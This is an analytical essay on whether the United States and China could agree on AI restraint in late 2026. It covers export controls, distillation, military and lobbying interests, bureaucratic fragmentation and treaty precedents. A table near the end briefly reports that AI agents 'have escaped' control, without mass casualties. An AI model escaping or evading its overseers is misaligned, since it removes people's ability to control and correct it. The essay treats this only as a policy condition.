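American export controls are meant to preserve the gap, and they have become a major source of mistrust. On 16 November, the day Trump left for the Asian trip on which he met Xi, the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Suppliers need a licence for any data centre that serves such companies above a threshold of computing power roughly equal to 760 H100 chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand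 and Brazil, though American companies that file monthly reports are exempt.

Xiao had urged both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. But Washington saw the rule as closing a loophole, since a ban on selling chips does little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in Malaysia.

The United States allows China to buy the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip. In May, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had approval to buy up to 75,000 each. But the chips must pass through the United States for testing, and the American government takes a share of the revenue. According to Fudan University, Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden access. AsiaOne reports that in November, Bessent described a "paucity of orders".

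The H200 dispute is a bad sign for verification. If China will not buy chips that American officials have handled, it will probably be at least as suspicious of American monitoring equipment in its data centres. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which inspectors would find harder to track through foreign sales records. The November rule could help, though, because it requires overseas data centres to identify their users, and an international register of chips would need much the same information.

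### Distillation of American models

Distillation means training a smaller model on the answers of a more powerful one. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In 2024, for example, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used them to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

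American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of it could be theft of intellectual property. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. One American official called large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited better engineering, algorithms and data.

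If the American official is right, each new American model also helps Chinese companies, so the United States gains less from racing than it seems to, and a pause by American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Similarly, in Gan's example, the spread of the leader's methods provides 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. That figure comes from the model's assumptions, not measurement, but it shows why the dispute matters for an agreement as well as for trade.

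Distillation has led Washington to favor tighter controls rather than a pause. Bessent has suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry called such proposals hegemonic.

### Military and commercial interests

Armed forces want the models that a treaty would restrict. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The US National Security Agency defends networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds software flaws is useful for both.

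Military interest also makes the race look more threatening to the other side. Katzke and Futerman quote an essay in which Amodei hoped for "robust military superiority" for democracies, which a Chinese planner could reasonably take as a threat. China can keep pace with an American project if its espionage works, but otherwise it has more reason to attack the project before it succeeds. States have so far avoided giving up useful military capabilities, including in the autonomous-weapons talks. Bessent said that the November understanding on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

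Companies lobby in different directions. Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, which now provides around 5 per cent of its revenue, down from over 20 per cent. During the Beijing summit in May, Anthropic published a report that warned about loopholes in chip controls. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a political campaign network with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

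Some developers also say slowing down would be good. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for "voluntary slowdowns" until companies share safety standards. It is hard to show that lobbying has blocked any particular treaty, because the White House opposed global rules anyway. But lobbying can make restraint politically riskier for politicians, including those who think the danger is real.

### Divided governments

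Responsibility for AI is spread across many agencies in both capitals, so neither state is the single decision-maker that game theory assumes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who can test a frontier model are not the ones with the power to act on the results.

CAISI has the most expertise in Washington in testing models, but it cannot license them or stop a release. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had previously worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Commerce Department officials announced the November chip rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid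 a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

China's Foreign Ministry conducts international talks but cannot direct the army, the economic planners or the Cyberspace Administration. The country's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes and does not itself test models. An American official might therefore reach an understanding with a counterpart who has no authority to carry it out.

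According to Asia Society, the 2024 Geneva channel did not survive the change of American president because the diplomats and White House officials who ran it had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. Slow agencies would also weaken a treaty already in force. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in responding to cheating shortens a sustainable pause from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay shortens it to 10.9.

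### Slow procedures and fast technology

Requiring consensus lets the least willing government set the terms, but a majority vote, like the one on Russia's text in the Second Committee, may leave out the countries that matter most.

Domestic law also makes agreement harder. An American president needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate to ratify a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, three years after President Clinton signed it. An executive agreement doesn't need that vote, but the next president can usually abandon it, so it is less reassuring to a rival.

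The second official American–Chinese talks on AI came more than two years after the first. Asia Society expects it to take at least another year or two to build a working arrangement with technical exchanges and political oversight. By then, many of the systems that prompted the talks will be obsolete. If computing power doubled every three months, rather than every six as Gan assumes, a pause would also become unsustainable sooner, after 10.9 months.

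### What has produced agreement before

A shared shock can speed up diplomacy. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it took effect a month later. Governments quickly accepted a duty to warn others, which put little burden on them, but a convention on reactor safety took until 1994.

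The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did much more. It limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists had reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, though they had not fully established the cause when governments signed. Four features of the agreement helped:

- **A threshold for taking effect.** The protocol needed at least eleven ratifications from countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so nobody had to accept its limits while most large users stayed out.
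- **Trade measures.** Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside the agreement, which made staying out less profitable.
- **Payments.** The fund for developing countries started at $160 million, and governments promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined.
- **Quick revision.** Members can tighten limits on chemicals already covered by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone.

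The economist Scott Barrett, whose work Gan cites, argues that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile. But the ozone problem was also easier to solve than AI. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if it acted alone, so the country did not face a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. CFCs had little military value. General-purpose frontier models have no comparable substitute, and armies want them.

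Small groups can also start an agreement that others join later. Seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began coordinating nuclear exports in 1975, and their group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members. It worked partly because both rivals belonged to it and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Chip-exporting countries could form a similar group for AI, but they now use export controls mainly against China.

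### Which conditions held in late 2026

| Condition | Earlier example | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders fear the danger more than a rival's lead | CFCs, where the harm outweighed the cost of cuts | No clear sign from Trump or Xi |
| A shock that rivals both take seriously | Chernobyl | Partly: agents have escaped, but without mass casualties |
| Cheating is likely to come to light | Missile inspections in the 1980s and 1990s | Possible for large training runs, doubtful for small experiments |
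| Payments or access for reluctant states | The Montreal Protocol's fund | H200 chips, on terms China distrusts |
| Trade measures against outsiders | The Montreal Protocol | They exist, but one rival uses them against the other |
| A core group with the main producers | The Nuclear Suppliers Group | Only the American–Chinese dialogue |

Most of the conditions for a halt or a common licensing system were missing. A duty to report serious incidents had better prospects, because a state gains little by hiding an accident that its victims will probably discover anyway. Both governments have already accepted the idea of warning each other through their planned incident channel.

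Chip access is the most obvious side payment, but experts disagree about whether to offer it. Fudan University calls chips the most practical test of both sides' sincerity. Thorbecke argues that governments should not trade chips for promises about catastrophic risks, since a quarrel over tariffs could then end the safety talks. A reasonable compromise would be to keep emergency warnings out of any bargain and to discuss trading chips only for limits that inspectors can check.

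Leaders' fear is the condition most likely to change quickly. One model's skill at hacking led the Trump administration, which had opposed most AI rules, to set up government tests. A disaster could have a larger effect, though leaders might respond by blaming each other and racing harder. Governments could make agreement after a disaster more likely by agreeing on draft texts in advance. In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published guidelines on reporting accidents, so negotiators had a text to start from after Chernobyl.
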